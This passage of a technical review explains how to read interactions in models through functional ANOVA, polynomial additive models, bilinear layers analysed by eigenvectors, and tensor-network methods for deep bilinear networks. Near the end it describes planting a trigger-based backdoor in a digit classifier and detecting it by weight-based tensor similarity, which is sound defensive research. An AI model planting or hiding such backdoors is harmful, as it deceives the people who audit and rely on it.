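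Functional ANOVA is a rule that fixes the split. It puts as much as possible into the main effects and leaves in the interaction only what no sum of single-variable curves can reproduce. Lengerich and colleagues calculate it by moving averages out of the table, a procedure they call purification:

1. Subtract each row's average and give it to the main effect of water. The averages are 11.5 for dry fields and 16 for watered ones, which leaves −1.5 and 1.5 in the first row and −4 and 4 in the second.
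2. Subtract each column's average, −2.75 and 2.75, and give it to the main effect of fertiliser. This leaves 1.25 and −1.25 in the first row and −1.25 and 1.25 in the second.
3. Subtract the average of each main effect and give it to the constant. The constant becomes 13.75, and the main effect of water becomes −2.25 or 2.25.

These are the Fourier coefficients from the −1/+1 coding. For curves and surfaces with independent inputs, the same rule gives

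f₀ = E[y]

f₁(x₁) = E[y | x₁] − f₀

f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = E[y | x₁, x₂] − f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂) − f₀

where y is the model's output and E[y | x₁] is its average over cases with that value of x₁. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output.

The split makes a difference in practice. In a boosted-tree model of Californian house prices, the raw heat map for latitude and longitude put the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this error. Lengerich and colleagues also trained models to imitate COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Many of the boosted trees' main effects changed sign after purification, so an auditor using the original effects could have drawn the wrong conclusion about what raises a defendant's score.

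### Correlated inputs

When inputs are correlated, the terms can't all be uncorrelated with one another. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) explains that uncorrelated terms follow from independent inputs, and that the property generally fails for realistic data. Statisticians use a weaker rule, hierarchical orthogonality. The interaction term for x₁ and x₂ must be uncorrelated with every function of x₁ alone and every function of x₂ alone, but the two main effects may be correlated with each other.

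The results can be surprising. Suppose a model computes exactly x₁x₂, and both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If they are independent, both main effects are zero and the whole output is interaction. If their correlation is 0.5, the rule gives each variable a U-shaped main effect:

fᵢ(xᵢ) = 0.4(xᵢ² − 1)

This is because x₂ now tends to have the same sign as x₁, so the product is usually large when x₁ is far from zero in either direction. Only the data have changed, not the model's formula. The two main effects are also correlated, so the variances of the terms no longer add up to the total variance.

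A purified plot therefore depends on the population as well as the model. In the COMPAS example, the sizes of the main effects depended on whether the researchers weighted all combinations of inputs equally or by how often they occurred. Equal weights have the drawback already noted for Fourier coefficients, but observed frequencies are unreliable for rare combinations.

There is also no general formula for the terms when inputs are correlated, and *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) calls computing them a difficult and open problem. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, make progress by constructing building blocks for each term from the distribution of the data, which reduces computing the decomposition to estimating coefficients. Their proof requires every combination of values within the inputs' ranges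 to be possible, which rules out inputs like income, spending and savings. In their experiments, main effects and pairwise interactions often captured most of the variance in a model's output.

### Scalable Polynomial Additive Models

By 2022, additive models worked well on small tables but struggled with thousands of inputs. Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, extended the low-rank idea to interactions of any order. Their Scalable Polynomial Additive Models (SPAM) have the form

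y = b + u·x + Σ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)² + Σ μᵢ(wᵢ·x)³ + …

The squared terms have the same form as the eigenvector formula in the first section. The cubes do the same for a three-index tensor, writing it as a sum of a few components that each consist of one vector and one weight. Ten cubic components for 100 variables need 1,010 numbers, and they determine the coefficients of all 161,700 triples. A reader can multiply out the brackets to recover any single coefficient. For example, the coefficient on x₁x₂ is twice the sum of λᵢvᵢ₁vᵢ₂. (The actual model first takes square roots or cube roots of the inputs, to keep the products on a similar scale.)

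Dubey and colleagues tested the method on four tabular datasets and three image datasets. The table below gives the better result from two versions of SPAM, one of which also learns a curve for each input. Lower scores are better for house prices, and higher scores are better for the rest.

| Task | Inputs | Linear | SPAM, pairs | SPAM, triples | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
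| House prices | 8 | 0.735 | 0.491 | 0.487 | 0.501 | 0.443 |
| Credit risk | 23 | 0.791 | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.794 | 0.793 |
| Forest type | 54 | 0.725 | 0.777 | 0.886 | 0.969 | 0.886 |
| Newsgroup topic | 146,016 | 0.824 | 0.847 | 0.852 | 0.849 | 0.768 |
| Bird species (200) | 278 | 0.745 | 0.779 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.719 |
| Bird species (1,486) | 278 | 0.393 | 0.469 | 0.472 | 0.458 | – |
| Household objects | 2,618 | 0.192 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.238 | – |

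Pairs were enough to match or nearly match the neural network on every task except forest type. On that task, a larger SPAM with triples reached 0.941, below the network's 0.969. XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, clearly beat SPAM on house prices and also did better on six of nine further datasets.

The researchers also ran a user study, with 150 online participants for each type of explanation. Participants saw eight bird pictures with explanations of how a model had classified them as one of two species. They then saw explanations for new birds, without the pictures, and guessed which species the model had chosen. Each explanation listed the seven most important terms. Participants guessed correctly 71% of the time with SPAM, 67% with a linear model and 65% with LIME explanations of a neural network. Accuracy was highest with seven terms and fell with longer explanations.

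Pairs evidently didn't confuse people, but the advantage over the linear model was small (p = 0.04), and the analysis excluded anyone who got the first guess wrong. The task also tested only whether people could use a short extract from the model. In a separate test on the 200 bird species, accuracy stayed competitive when the model used only 6% of the possible pairs, which is still about 2,300 pairs.

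### Additive models and black boxes today

In recent comparisons on tabular data, additive models with pairwise interactions performed close to the best black-box models, though they usually didn't rank first. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested one such model on the 300 datasets of the TALENT benchmark, where it ranked 11th of 29 methods in regression and 7th of 32 in classification. The model includes a surface, drawn as a heat map, for every pair of inputs, so with 100 inputs it would have 4,950 heat maps.

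Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested whether additive models lose less accuracy on unfamiliar data. They removed a region from the middle of each dataset, trained on the rest, and tested on the missing region. On 18 of the 22 datasets in the final comparison, the additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree method. The average advantage was 0.25 in R-squared, the share of variance explained, but two datasets account for more than half of that, and the median was about 0.12.

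A model can also do well with few pairwise interactions if they are the right ones. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses networks pretrained for tabular data to choose four interactions for an Explainable Boosting Machine. The resulting model ranked ahead of XGBoost on average across a collection of regression datasets, and a person could look through its four interactions in a few minutes.

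However, a model that beats XGBoost no longer necessarily beats the best black-box model. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods on 51 datasets chosen by hand from 1,053. With tuning and averaging over several versions of each model, the best deep-learning methods equalled or beat boosted trees, and pretrained networks did best on small datasets.

### Inputs without a plain meaning

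Most of these comparisons used columns that people had already defined, such as age or income. In SPAM's image experiments, a 50-layer neural network first converted each picture of a bird into scores for 278 attributes, such as beak shape and wing colour, and SPAM predicted the species from those scores alone. The coefficients explain the step from attributes to species, but not how the network recognised a beak. If the network's "hooked beak" score responds to something in the background, the coefficient for that score reflects the background too.

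Multiplying raw pixels wouldn't solve this, because the same two pixels may show an eye and a wing in one picture and two patches of sky in the next. Text is a little easier, because words have meanings of their own. For the newsgroup task, SPAM used how often each word occurred in a post, which is enough to tell hockey from astronomy. But word counts are the same for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Giving each position in the text its own inputs would preserve the order, but the coefficient on "bank" as the third word would have to cover both riverbanks and lenders.

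## Can the weights of a single bilinear neural layer be read like regression coefficients?

A neural network can learn its own inputs, instead of using columns people defined, and learn which of them to multiply. In a bilinear layer, multiplication is the only nonlinear step, so the layer is exactly a regression on pairwise products. We can compute every coefficient from the weights, but there are usually far too many to read.

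### The layer as a regression

A bilinear layer multiplies its input vector x by two weight matrices, W and V, and then multiplies the two results entry by entry, which the symbol ⊙ stands for:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Each neuron is therefore the product of two linear models of the same inputs. Suppose there are two inputs, and the neuron's rows in W and V are (1, 2) and (3, 1). Its activation is

(x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁² + 7x₁x₂ + 2x₂²

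With more inputs, each squared input and each product of two different inputs has a coefficient. If the two rows are a and b, the coefficient on xᵢxⱼ for i ≠ j is aᵢbⱼ + aⱼbᵢ.

This regression has no constant and no main effects. Adding biases c and d to the two linear models supplies them:

(a·x + c)(b·x + d) = (a·x)(b·x) + d(a·x) + c(b·x) + cd

Pearce and colleagues left the biases out of most of their networks because this didn't harm performance, but it goes against the principle of marginality. Without biases, an input and its negative always give the same output, so the layer can't represent a simple upward slope. This matters less in a transformer, because the residual stream also carries the original vector past the layer.

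Bilinear layers had already performed about as well as standard ones in language models when Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed using them because they are easier to analyse. A bilinear neuron is always a sum over pairs of inputs, whereas a ReLU neuron with a hundred inputs can contain interactions among all hundred. For example, if the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) outputs 1 when all three are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it equals the three-way interaction x₁x₂x₃.

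The pairs can also be pairs of features rather than raw activations. If the input is a sum of features, x = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + …, where each f is a direction and each s is its strength, multiplying out the brackets gives a coefficient for every pair of features.

Sharkey offered no experiments and expected too many coefficients to read them all. A layer with 512 inputs has 131,328 for each output. He suggested starting with the largest ones or breaking the whole tensor into simpler parts. He also acknowledged that the proposal assumes people can understand very large linear maps. If they can't, he wrote, interpreting networks from the inside "would be doomed even for large linear regressions". The earlier sections give some reason to doubt this assumption.

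### From a table of coefficients to eigenvectors

Pearce and colleagues, who include Sharkey, reduce the coefficients to a shorter list in four steps:

1. Choose an output direction u, which gives a weight to each neuron. To study a classifier's score for the digit 5, for example, use the weights with which the final layer turns the neurons into that score.
2. Add up the neurons' tables of pair weights, using u. The result is the interaction matrix Q, whose entries are qᵢⱼ = Σ uₐWₐᵢVₐⱼ, summed over the neurons a.
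3. Replace Q with its symmetric part by averaging each entry with its mirror image across the diagonal.
4. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of Q, and start with the eigenvalues furthest from zero.

Step 2 is needed because the coefficients of different neurons may cancel when the output combines them. Suppose a second neuron computes x₁x₂, and the output is the first neuron minus seven times the second. The output is then 3x₁² + 2x₂², which has no interaction between the two inputs even though both neurons do.

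Step 3 is the even split described in the first section, so it changes no prediction. The individual weights are partly arbitrary, because doubling a neuron's row in W and halving its row in V, or swapping the two rows, leaves the function unchanged. Step 3 removes this ambiguity because all these versions give the same symmetric matrix.

The simplest interaction, y = x₁x₂, shows what step 4 does. Its interaction matrix has a 1 in the first row and second column and zeros elsewhere. Symmetrising gives

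| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | ½ |
| x₂ | ½ | 0 |

An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses. Multiplying (1, 1) by this matrix gives (½, ½), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue ½. Multiplying (1, −1) gives (−½, ½), so its eigenvalue is −½. The two eigenvectors correspond to the sum and difference from the first section, which split x₁x₂ into ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². The table gives the two components for four inputs.

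| x₁ | x₂ | Positive component | Negative component | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A pure interaction therefore appears as one positive and one negative component of equal size, which cancel when only one input is on. Someone who looked only at the positive component would wrongly conclude that the output responds when only x₁ is on.

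The same pattern holds for any single neuron. As Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) note in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, the product of two linear functions has at most two components. One is positive and the other negative, but if the two functions are multiples of each other, there is only one component. An output that combines hundreds of neurons can have as many components as there are inputs. The method saves work only if most eigenvalues are close to zero.

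### Handwritten digits

Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on small image classifiers. The datasets included MNIST, which has 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which has images of clothing. Each network had a linear map, one bilinear layer and a second linear map that produced a score for each class. Because the first map is linear, an eigenvector can be converted back to pixels and viewed as a picture.

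Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero, and many of the pictures were recognisable. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors showed the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two showed the bottom of the digit. Negative eigenvectors tended to show strokes that rule a digit out, such as an upward curve where the top stroke of the 5 should be. For clothing, the eigenvectors showed edges, including the gap between trouser legs.

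Each picture has positive and negative regions. The match is squared, so an image scores highly if it fits either the positive or the negative regions, but their contributions cancel if it fits both.

The cancellation between components also matters in practice. In the earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) found that the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The network could still tell the digits apart, probably because the top negative eigenvector detected a horizontal line in the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 lacks. In the later paper, a badly drawn 5 matched the positive eigenvectors of 5, 6 and 8 about equally well. The network classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 the least.

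Like an unstandardised regression coefficient, an eigenvalue doesn't show how much its component varies in real data. A component with a large eigenvalue contributes little if few images match it. The 2024 paper therefore ranked some eigenvectors by their average activation instead. The top eigenvector by activation usually had the largest or second-largest eigenvalue, so the choice of ranking made little difference for these networks.

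Two measurements suggest that the pictures describe the network well. In the first, Pearce and colleagues compared the eigenvectors of networks trained from different random starting points, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The top eigenvectors had similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on the size of the network, and larger networks were generally more consistent. By comparison, the coefficients of a regression with strongly correlated inputs can change a lot from sample to sample.

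The other measurement is the accuracy that remains after most eigenvectors are removed. In a network with 300 inputs to its bilinear layer and an accuracy of about 98%, keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than 1%. A reader could therefore look at pictures of ten eigenvectors per digit instead of reading 45,150 coefficients.

### Noise, overfitting and altered images

The pictures were clear only if the researchers added noise during training. Without it, many eigenvectors had large values near the edges of the image, where pixels are seldom on. The training images barely constrain the weights on these pixels, so the weights can take almost any value. The same problem occurs in regression, where a coefficient is imprecise if its variable hardly varies.

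Adding random noise during training removed the large values at the edges. Weight decay, which penalises large weights much as ridge regression does, reduced the number of important eigenvectors. In the 2024 paper, a network trained with both was as accurate as one trained with neither, but its eigenvectors were much easier to recognise. So the bilinear form makes the coefficients available, but doesn't guarantee that they are understandable.

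Messy eigenvectors can still be useful because they show what the network has overfitted. Pearce and colleagues used them to design patterns that fool the network. For the digit 3, they calculated a pattern that matched one eigenvector and was at right angles to the others in a chosen set. Adding this pattern to images reduced accuracy more, and made the network answer "3" more often, than adding the same pattern with its pixels shuffled. In a network trained without noise, a pattern also worked when it was confined to pixels at the outer edge that were on in fewer than 1% of images.

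The researchers designed these patterns without running the network or training anything. This is stronger evidence than recognisable pictures because it shows that the eigenvectors predict how the network will respond to images unlike those it was trained on.

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, put a mild nonlinearity back into one half of the bilinear layer's product. The most important eigenvectors had a similarity of at least 0.95 to those of a bilinear layer. But the nonlinearity makes the layer no longer exactly quadratic, so the eigenvectors only approximate what it computes.

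### Recovering a hidden rule

Recognisable pictures might still be misleading about how the network works, so it helps to have a case with a known answer. In 2023 Stephen Casper published a network trained to label MNIST images by a secret rule, and challenged others to find it. According to *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, images very close to a target image or very far from it got one label, and images in between got the other. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) solved the challenge in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* by combining methods, which took considerable care and insight.

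Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on a version of this task in which the answer was "true" if an image closely resembled either the target, a handwritten 1, or the target's photographic negative. They took the difference between the "true" and "false" scores as the output direction. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the others were close to zero. The eigenvector for the large eigenvalue, displayed as a picture, was the target image. They didn't need the training data or a hint about what to look for to find it.

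The result is impressive, but the test was easier than the original. The method does not apply to Casper's network, which was not bilinear. The rule also suited the method almost perfectly, because "similar to the target or to its opposite" is close to a squared match with one direction, which is what an eigenvector component measures. A rule about the number of closed loops in a digit would have been a harder test.

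Biases mattered in this task because the network had to compare the similarity with a threshold. Without them, it learned other quadratic patterns that worked poorly on new images.

### Interactions in a language model

In a language model, a layer's inputs and outputs have no plain meaning and can't be viewed as images. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on both sides of a bilinear layer and used the resulting features instead. The model was a six-layer transformer with about 33 million weights, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

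The layer's input vectors had 512 entries, and the autoencoder described them with 2,048 features. Sharkey had shown that the coefficients can be rewritten for pairs of features, which here gives about two million coefficients for each output feature. But each autoencoder used only 30 features at a time, so at most 465 of these coefficients, including those on squared features, affect the output for a particular token.

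One example the researchers describe in detail is an output feature in layer 4 that they call "not-good". It responds to words like "not" and "never", and makes the model more likely to continue with words like "good" or "safe". Its largest coefficients are on products of two kinds of input feature, one marking a negation and the other promoting words like "bad" or "sad". The coefficients on the squares of these features are close to zero, so neither kind activates the output feature by itself.

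The interaction matrix has two eigenvalues that stand out from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66. This is the pattern from the x₁x₂ example. When only the sentiment feature is active, it matches both eigenvectors about equally and the two components cancel. When a negation is also present, the positive component dominates. (The paper's wording is inconsistent, because it calls the same group of sentiment features negative in one sentence and positive in another. This affects which way the circuit flips the sentiment, but not how the multiplication works.)

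Values computed from these two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's real activity, so they account for a little under half of its variation. For large activations, the correlation was 0.76. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit, so it shows that a language model can contain a readable interaction, but not that such interactions are common.

Their broader test covered many features in the TinyStories model and in two models trained on web text, one with 12 layers and 162 million weights and the other with 16 layers and 335 million weights. In each model, they chose a layer about two thirds of the way through and compared each output feature's activity with an approximation from its top few eigenvectors.

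With one eigenvector per feature, the average correlation was about 0.65. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. This suggests that the "not-good" feature was not unusual in depending on a few components. However, the researchers calculated the correlations only over inputs that activated the feature, so wrongly predicting activity on other inputs did not lower the scores. They report that the correlations for inactive features were generally lower.

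These results come from analyzing one layer at a time. The next section covers stacked layers and how much performance a network loses by using bilinear layers.

### How the choice of output direction affects the result

*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, counts interpretability among the least developed uses of tensors in the field and describes a bilinear layer as analysable from its weights alone. Weights alone are enough for the digit classifiers, where the task supplies the output directions. In the language models, the directions came from sparse autoencoders, which depend on the text used to train them. Pearce and colleagues list this dependence among the limitations of their method.

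One of their experiments shows how much it matters. They trained five autoencoders on the output of the same layer in the 16-layer model, each for twice as long as the one before.

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Average correlation, two eigenvectors | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

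The language model's weights were the same throughout, and the autoencoders reconstructed its activations almost equally well. Yet two eigenvectors approximated the features of the longest-trained autoencoder far better than those of the shortest-trained one. It seems plausible, if hopeful, that longer training brings the features closer to quantities that the layer really computes from simple interactions. Either way, whether a layer looks simple depends on the directions chosen as well as on its weights.

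Autoencoders trained on the same data can also learn different features if they start from different random points. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders this way on the same layer of Llama 3 8B. In one case with 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. The type of autoencoder that Pearce and colleagues used, which keeps a fixed number of features active, was more sensitive to the starting point than an older type.

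The 30% figure may make the disagreement look more serious than it is. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Unstable features each have little effect, and many respond to rare surface details of the text. A researcher could therefore check whether a feature reappears in a second autoencoder before interpreting its interaction matrix.

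Researchers can also find output directions from the weights alone, without choosing them in advance. Pearce and colleagues flattened the three-index tensor into a matrix, with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, and used a standard decomposition to find the output directions with the largest overall weights. For MNIST, the most important direction roughly separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from digits with a strong horizontal one, particularly 5. However, they found the results no easier to interpret than those for individual digits, and some of the less important directions were hard to describe.

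### When eigenvectors don't match concepts

Even with a good output direction, the mathematics requires the eigenvectors to be at right angles, and the concepts a network uses may not be. Suppose an output depends on two quantities, x₁ and x₁ + x₂, and squares each of them:

y = x₁² + (x₁ + x₂)² = 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂²

The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, so they can't both be eigenvectors. The top eigenvector is (1, 0.62), which lies between them, and the other is (0.62, −1). Together they reproduce the output exactly, but neither corresponds to one of the original quantities.

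If two eigenvalues are equal, their eigenvectors aren't unique. For example, x₁² + x₂² is the same function as ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)², so the function doesn't determine which pair of directions to use. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate their eigenvectors by a large angle. This is another reason to trust the few largest, well-separated components more than the rest.

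Squaring can also combine unrelated patterns in one eigenvector, because the eigenvector's positive and negative regions can each detect something different. In the 2024 paper, one eigenvector for the digit 1 detected 1s slanting in different directions. Pearce and colleagues expected the problem to be worse in language models, where each input contains only a few of the possible features. They suggested that if every digit occupied one quarter of an image, a single eigenvector could contain a separate pattern for each quarter. Few images would match two of the patterns, so the patterns would rarely interfere.

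Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*. They consider a layer learning a target interaction matrix made of several orthogonal components. Under their assumptions, each component's strength changes at a rate that depends on its own error, and learning one doesn't disturb the others, so someone could then remove a component without damaging the rest. But the derivation assumes that the learned matrix already lines up with the target's components and that training compares the two matrices directly. It explains why a bilinear layer might keep orthogonal components separate, but it isn't evidence that concepts in language are orthogonal.

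An alternative is to interpret several eigenvectors together. In the 45-degree example, the top two eigenvectors span the same plane as the two original quantities, even though the individual directions differ. Later work by Dooms and colleagues supports this approach. They trained autoencoders whose features are quadratic functions, and compared versions that differed only in how strongly training favoured sparse activity. Individual features agreed by only 15–50%, but the spaces the features spanned together agreed by more than 90% when the sparsity was similar.

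A space with several dimensions is harder to describe than a single direction. In Qwen 3.5, an ordinary language model with 0.8 billion weights, one quadratic feature responded to mentions of the United States. Its activations formed several small clusters in three dimensions, with separate clusters for the parts of "U.S.". Five dimensions captured most features well when the researchers limited how many directions each feature could combine. Without that limit, most features used nearly all the available dimensions.

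## Does reading the weights still work in deep networks and language models?

In a deep network, a bilinear layer affects the network's output only through the later layers. If every layer is bilinear, we can in principle multiply them all out to get a single exact formula for the output in terms of the input, but even for three layers this formula is far too long to write down. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn about the formula without writing it out.

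### How depth multiplies the coefficients

Suppose a first layer computes h₁ = x₁x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₃, and a neuron in the second layer multiplies the two:

h₁h₂ = x₁²x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The output contains a three-way interaction, x₁x₂x₃, but neither layer has a coefficient for it. The interaction appears only when we combine the layers. In a larger network, many pairs of neurons can contribute to the same product, and their contributions may add up or cancel, so finding even one coefficient requires finding every contribution to it.

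Since the degree can double with every layer, as noted earlier, L layers can reach degree 2^L. Take a network with three layers, each 256 numbers wide. Every product in its formula has eight factors, chosen from the 256 inputs and a constant 1. The full tensor therefore has 257⁸ entries for each output, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁹. Many of these weight the same product in a different order, but merging them still leaves about 5 × 10¹⁴ coefficients. Reading one per second would take almost 17 million years. (The safety organisation Redwood Research met the same explosion of terms when it expanded ordinary networks as polynomials, which the next section covers.)

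### Storing the coefficients as a tree

The three layers have only about 395,000 weights. These determine all 10¹⁹ entries because the large tensor is a tree of small ones. The third layer's tensor multiplies two copies of the second layer's output. Each of those copies comes from two copies of the first layer's output, and each of these comes from two copies of the input. The tree has seven small tensors and eight copies of the input, but the tensors within a layer are identical, so the network stores only one per layer. Mathematicians and physicists call this a tensor network.

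The tree also provides shortcuts for some calculations. For example, multiplying every entry of (1, 2) by every entry of (3, 1) gives a table with the entries 3, 1, 6 and 2, and doing the same with (2, 0) and (1, 1) gives 2, 2, 0 and 0. We can find the dot product of the two tables by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, which gives 6 + 2 = 8. We can also get 8 without building the tables, by multiplying the dot product of (1, 2) and (2, 0), which is 2, by that of (3, 1) and (1, 1), which is 4. If each table came from eight lists of 257 numbers, the shortcut would take eight dot products instead of 10¹⁹ multiplications.

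A deep network's tensor is a sum of many such products, but the shortcut still works if we apply it one layer at a time. To compare networks A and B, we keep a matrix G. Each entry of G is the dot product of two full tensors, one for an output of A's current layer and one for an output of B's. Suppose a neuron in A's next layer computes (a·h)(b·h), where h is the current layer's output, and a neuron in B's next layer computes (c·h′)(d·h′). The dot product of their full tensors is

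½[(a·Gc)(b·Gd) + (a·Gd)(b·Gc)]

The two terms cover the two ways of pairing the factors. Each step uses only one layer's weights and the previous G, so computation grows linearly with the number of layers, even though the number of coefficients grows far faster.

### A three-layer digit classifier

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) uses the tree to find the few directions that matter most to a whole network. The networks are stacks of bilinear layers called χ-nets, short for "compositionally and hierarchically interpretable networks". A constant input of 1 lets them use lower-degree products as well as those of the highest degree.

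Their method relies on the fact that the activations between two layers have no fixed coordinate system. If we rotate the activations leaving one layer and rotate them back as they enter the next, the weights change but the output doesn't. The method uses this freedom to choose informative directions:

1. Orthogonalisation: starting from the input, split each layer into a part that preserves lengths and angles and a remainder, and move the remainder into the next layer.
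2. Diagonalisation: for each connection between layers, calculate a matrix that measures how much each direction contributes to the tensor of the whole network. Its eigenvectors are the new directions, and its eigenvalues rank them.
3. Truncation: remove the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

The eigenvectors in the last section came from one layer's weights. The ranking here also accounts for the later layers, so a direction with large weights in one layer ranks low if it has little or no effect on the later layers' output.

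Dooms and colleagues applied the method to a three-layer network trained to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset). The network was about 85% accurate. It stayed that accurate after they removed about 70% of its dimensions, and became only slightly less accurate after they removed about 90%. The table shows the effective number of directions at each connection, which counts weak directions less than strong ones, for this method and for an ordinary decomposition that ignores the rest of the network.

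| Connection | Ordinary decomposition | Whole-network method |
|---|---|---|
| After the initial linear map | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

Someone who analysed the layers separately would have thought the network far more complicated than it was.

In the first two layers, products with the constant 1, which are just main effects, made up about 90% of the size of the interaction matrices. These layers were therefore close to linear, and most of the real interactions were in the third layer, so the researchers could trace the third layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels as if the earlier layers were linear. The resulting pictures looked like digits.

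But this was an easy case, because the network behaved much like a single quadratic layer, although it could have used products of eight factors. A χ-net with one layer reaches 83.8% on this task, and two more layers add a total of 1.6 points. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models, which may have complex interactions across several layers, to be harder to interpret comprehensively. The new directions are also at right angles to one another, so the method can blend concepts whose directions are not, as it could in a single layer.

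Even in this network, a few components didn't always explain the output. One image of a 3 looked rather like a 9, and the component with the largest positive effect favoured 9. But many small negative components lowered the score for 9, so 3 scored slightly higher.

The error guarantee for truncation is also harder to meet in deeper networks. To keep the relative error in the network's tensor below ε, the method can discard at most a share of ε²/15 at each connection in a three-layer network, and ε²/2,047 in a ten-layer one. The guarantee covers the tensor's coefficients, and Dooms and colleagues have not yet derived one for the network's performance.

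In their abstract, they describe the accuracy of χ-nets as equal to that of ordinary networks. Their own results show a small, consistent gap:

| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ-net | 83.8% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| ReLU network | 85.7% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% |
| Gap (points) | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The gap could be wider when data are scarce. Dooms and colleagues found that more passes over the same data help ReLU networks but sometimes don't help χ-nets.

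### Comparing two networks by their weights

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the tree to answer the narrower question of whether two networks compute the same function. Comparing their outputs on test data misses any difference that appears only on other inputs. A direct comparison of their weights finds differences that don't affect the function, such as the order of the neurons.

Their measure, tensor similarity, is the cosine similarity of the two networks' full tensors after symmetrising. It equals 1 exactly when one network's output is always a positive multiple of the other's. The version they use also measures how well the two outputs match on average when the inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution. These averages have exact formulas, so they can be computed without sampling inputs. For example, x₁² and x₂² have no terms in common, but neither is ever negative, so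 they match to some extent. The average of x₁²x₂² is 1 and the average of x₁⁴ is 3, which gives a similarity of 1/3.

The guarantee is weaker for deep networks. Symmetrising the whole tensor would require writing it out, so the researchers symmetrise each layer separately, which misses some matches. Suppose one network computes x₁x₂x₃x₄ as (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) and another computes it as (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄). The functions are the same, but the layer-by-layer formula gives a similarity of 0 because none of the first network's intermediate products matches any of the second's. So a low score doesn't prove that two deep networks compute different functions, although a score of 1 still proves that their functions are the same up to scale.

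One test involved a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. The researchers trained a one-layer bilinear network on images of house numbers. They then added a small black diamond to the upper right corner of 10% of the images, labelled those images 9, and continued training. The network then classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%.

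They saved copies of the network throughout training and compared them in pairs. The score below is the average similarity of two copies from the same side of the attack (both before or both after it) minus the average similarity of two copies from opposite sides, so a higher score means a clearer change.

| What they compared | Score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Individual weight matrices | 0.15 |
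| Full tensor | 0.24 |
| Part of the tensor for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs works best for someone who already knows the trigger. Otherwise, the tensor gives a much stronger signal than clean images do, and checking each digit's part of the tensor points to the class under attack.

However, the test needs a copy of the network from before the attack, which someone who receives only the finished network may not have. The scores also don't reveal the diamond. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cover detecting a change more thoroughly than tracing it to the components that cause it.

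The measure also detects harmless changes, so an auditor can't treat every change as an attack. In another experiment, the researchers added digits to the training data one at a time, then removed the 9s and later restored them. After the removal, the part of the tensor for 9 resembled the one from before the network had seen a 9. This shows that the measure follows real changes in what a network has learned.

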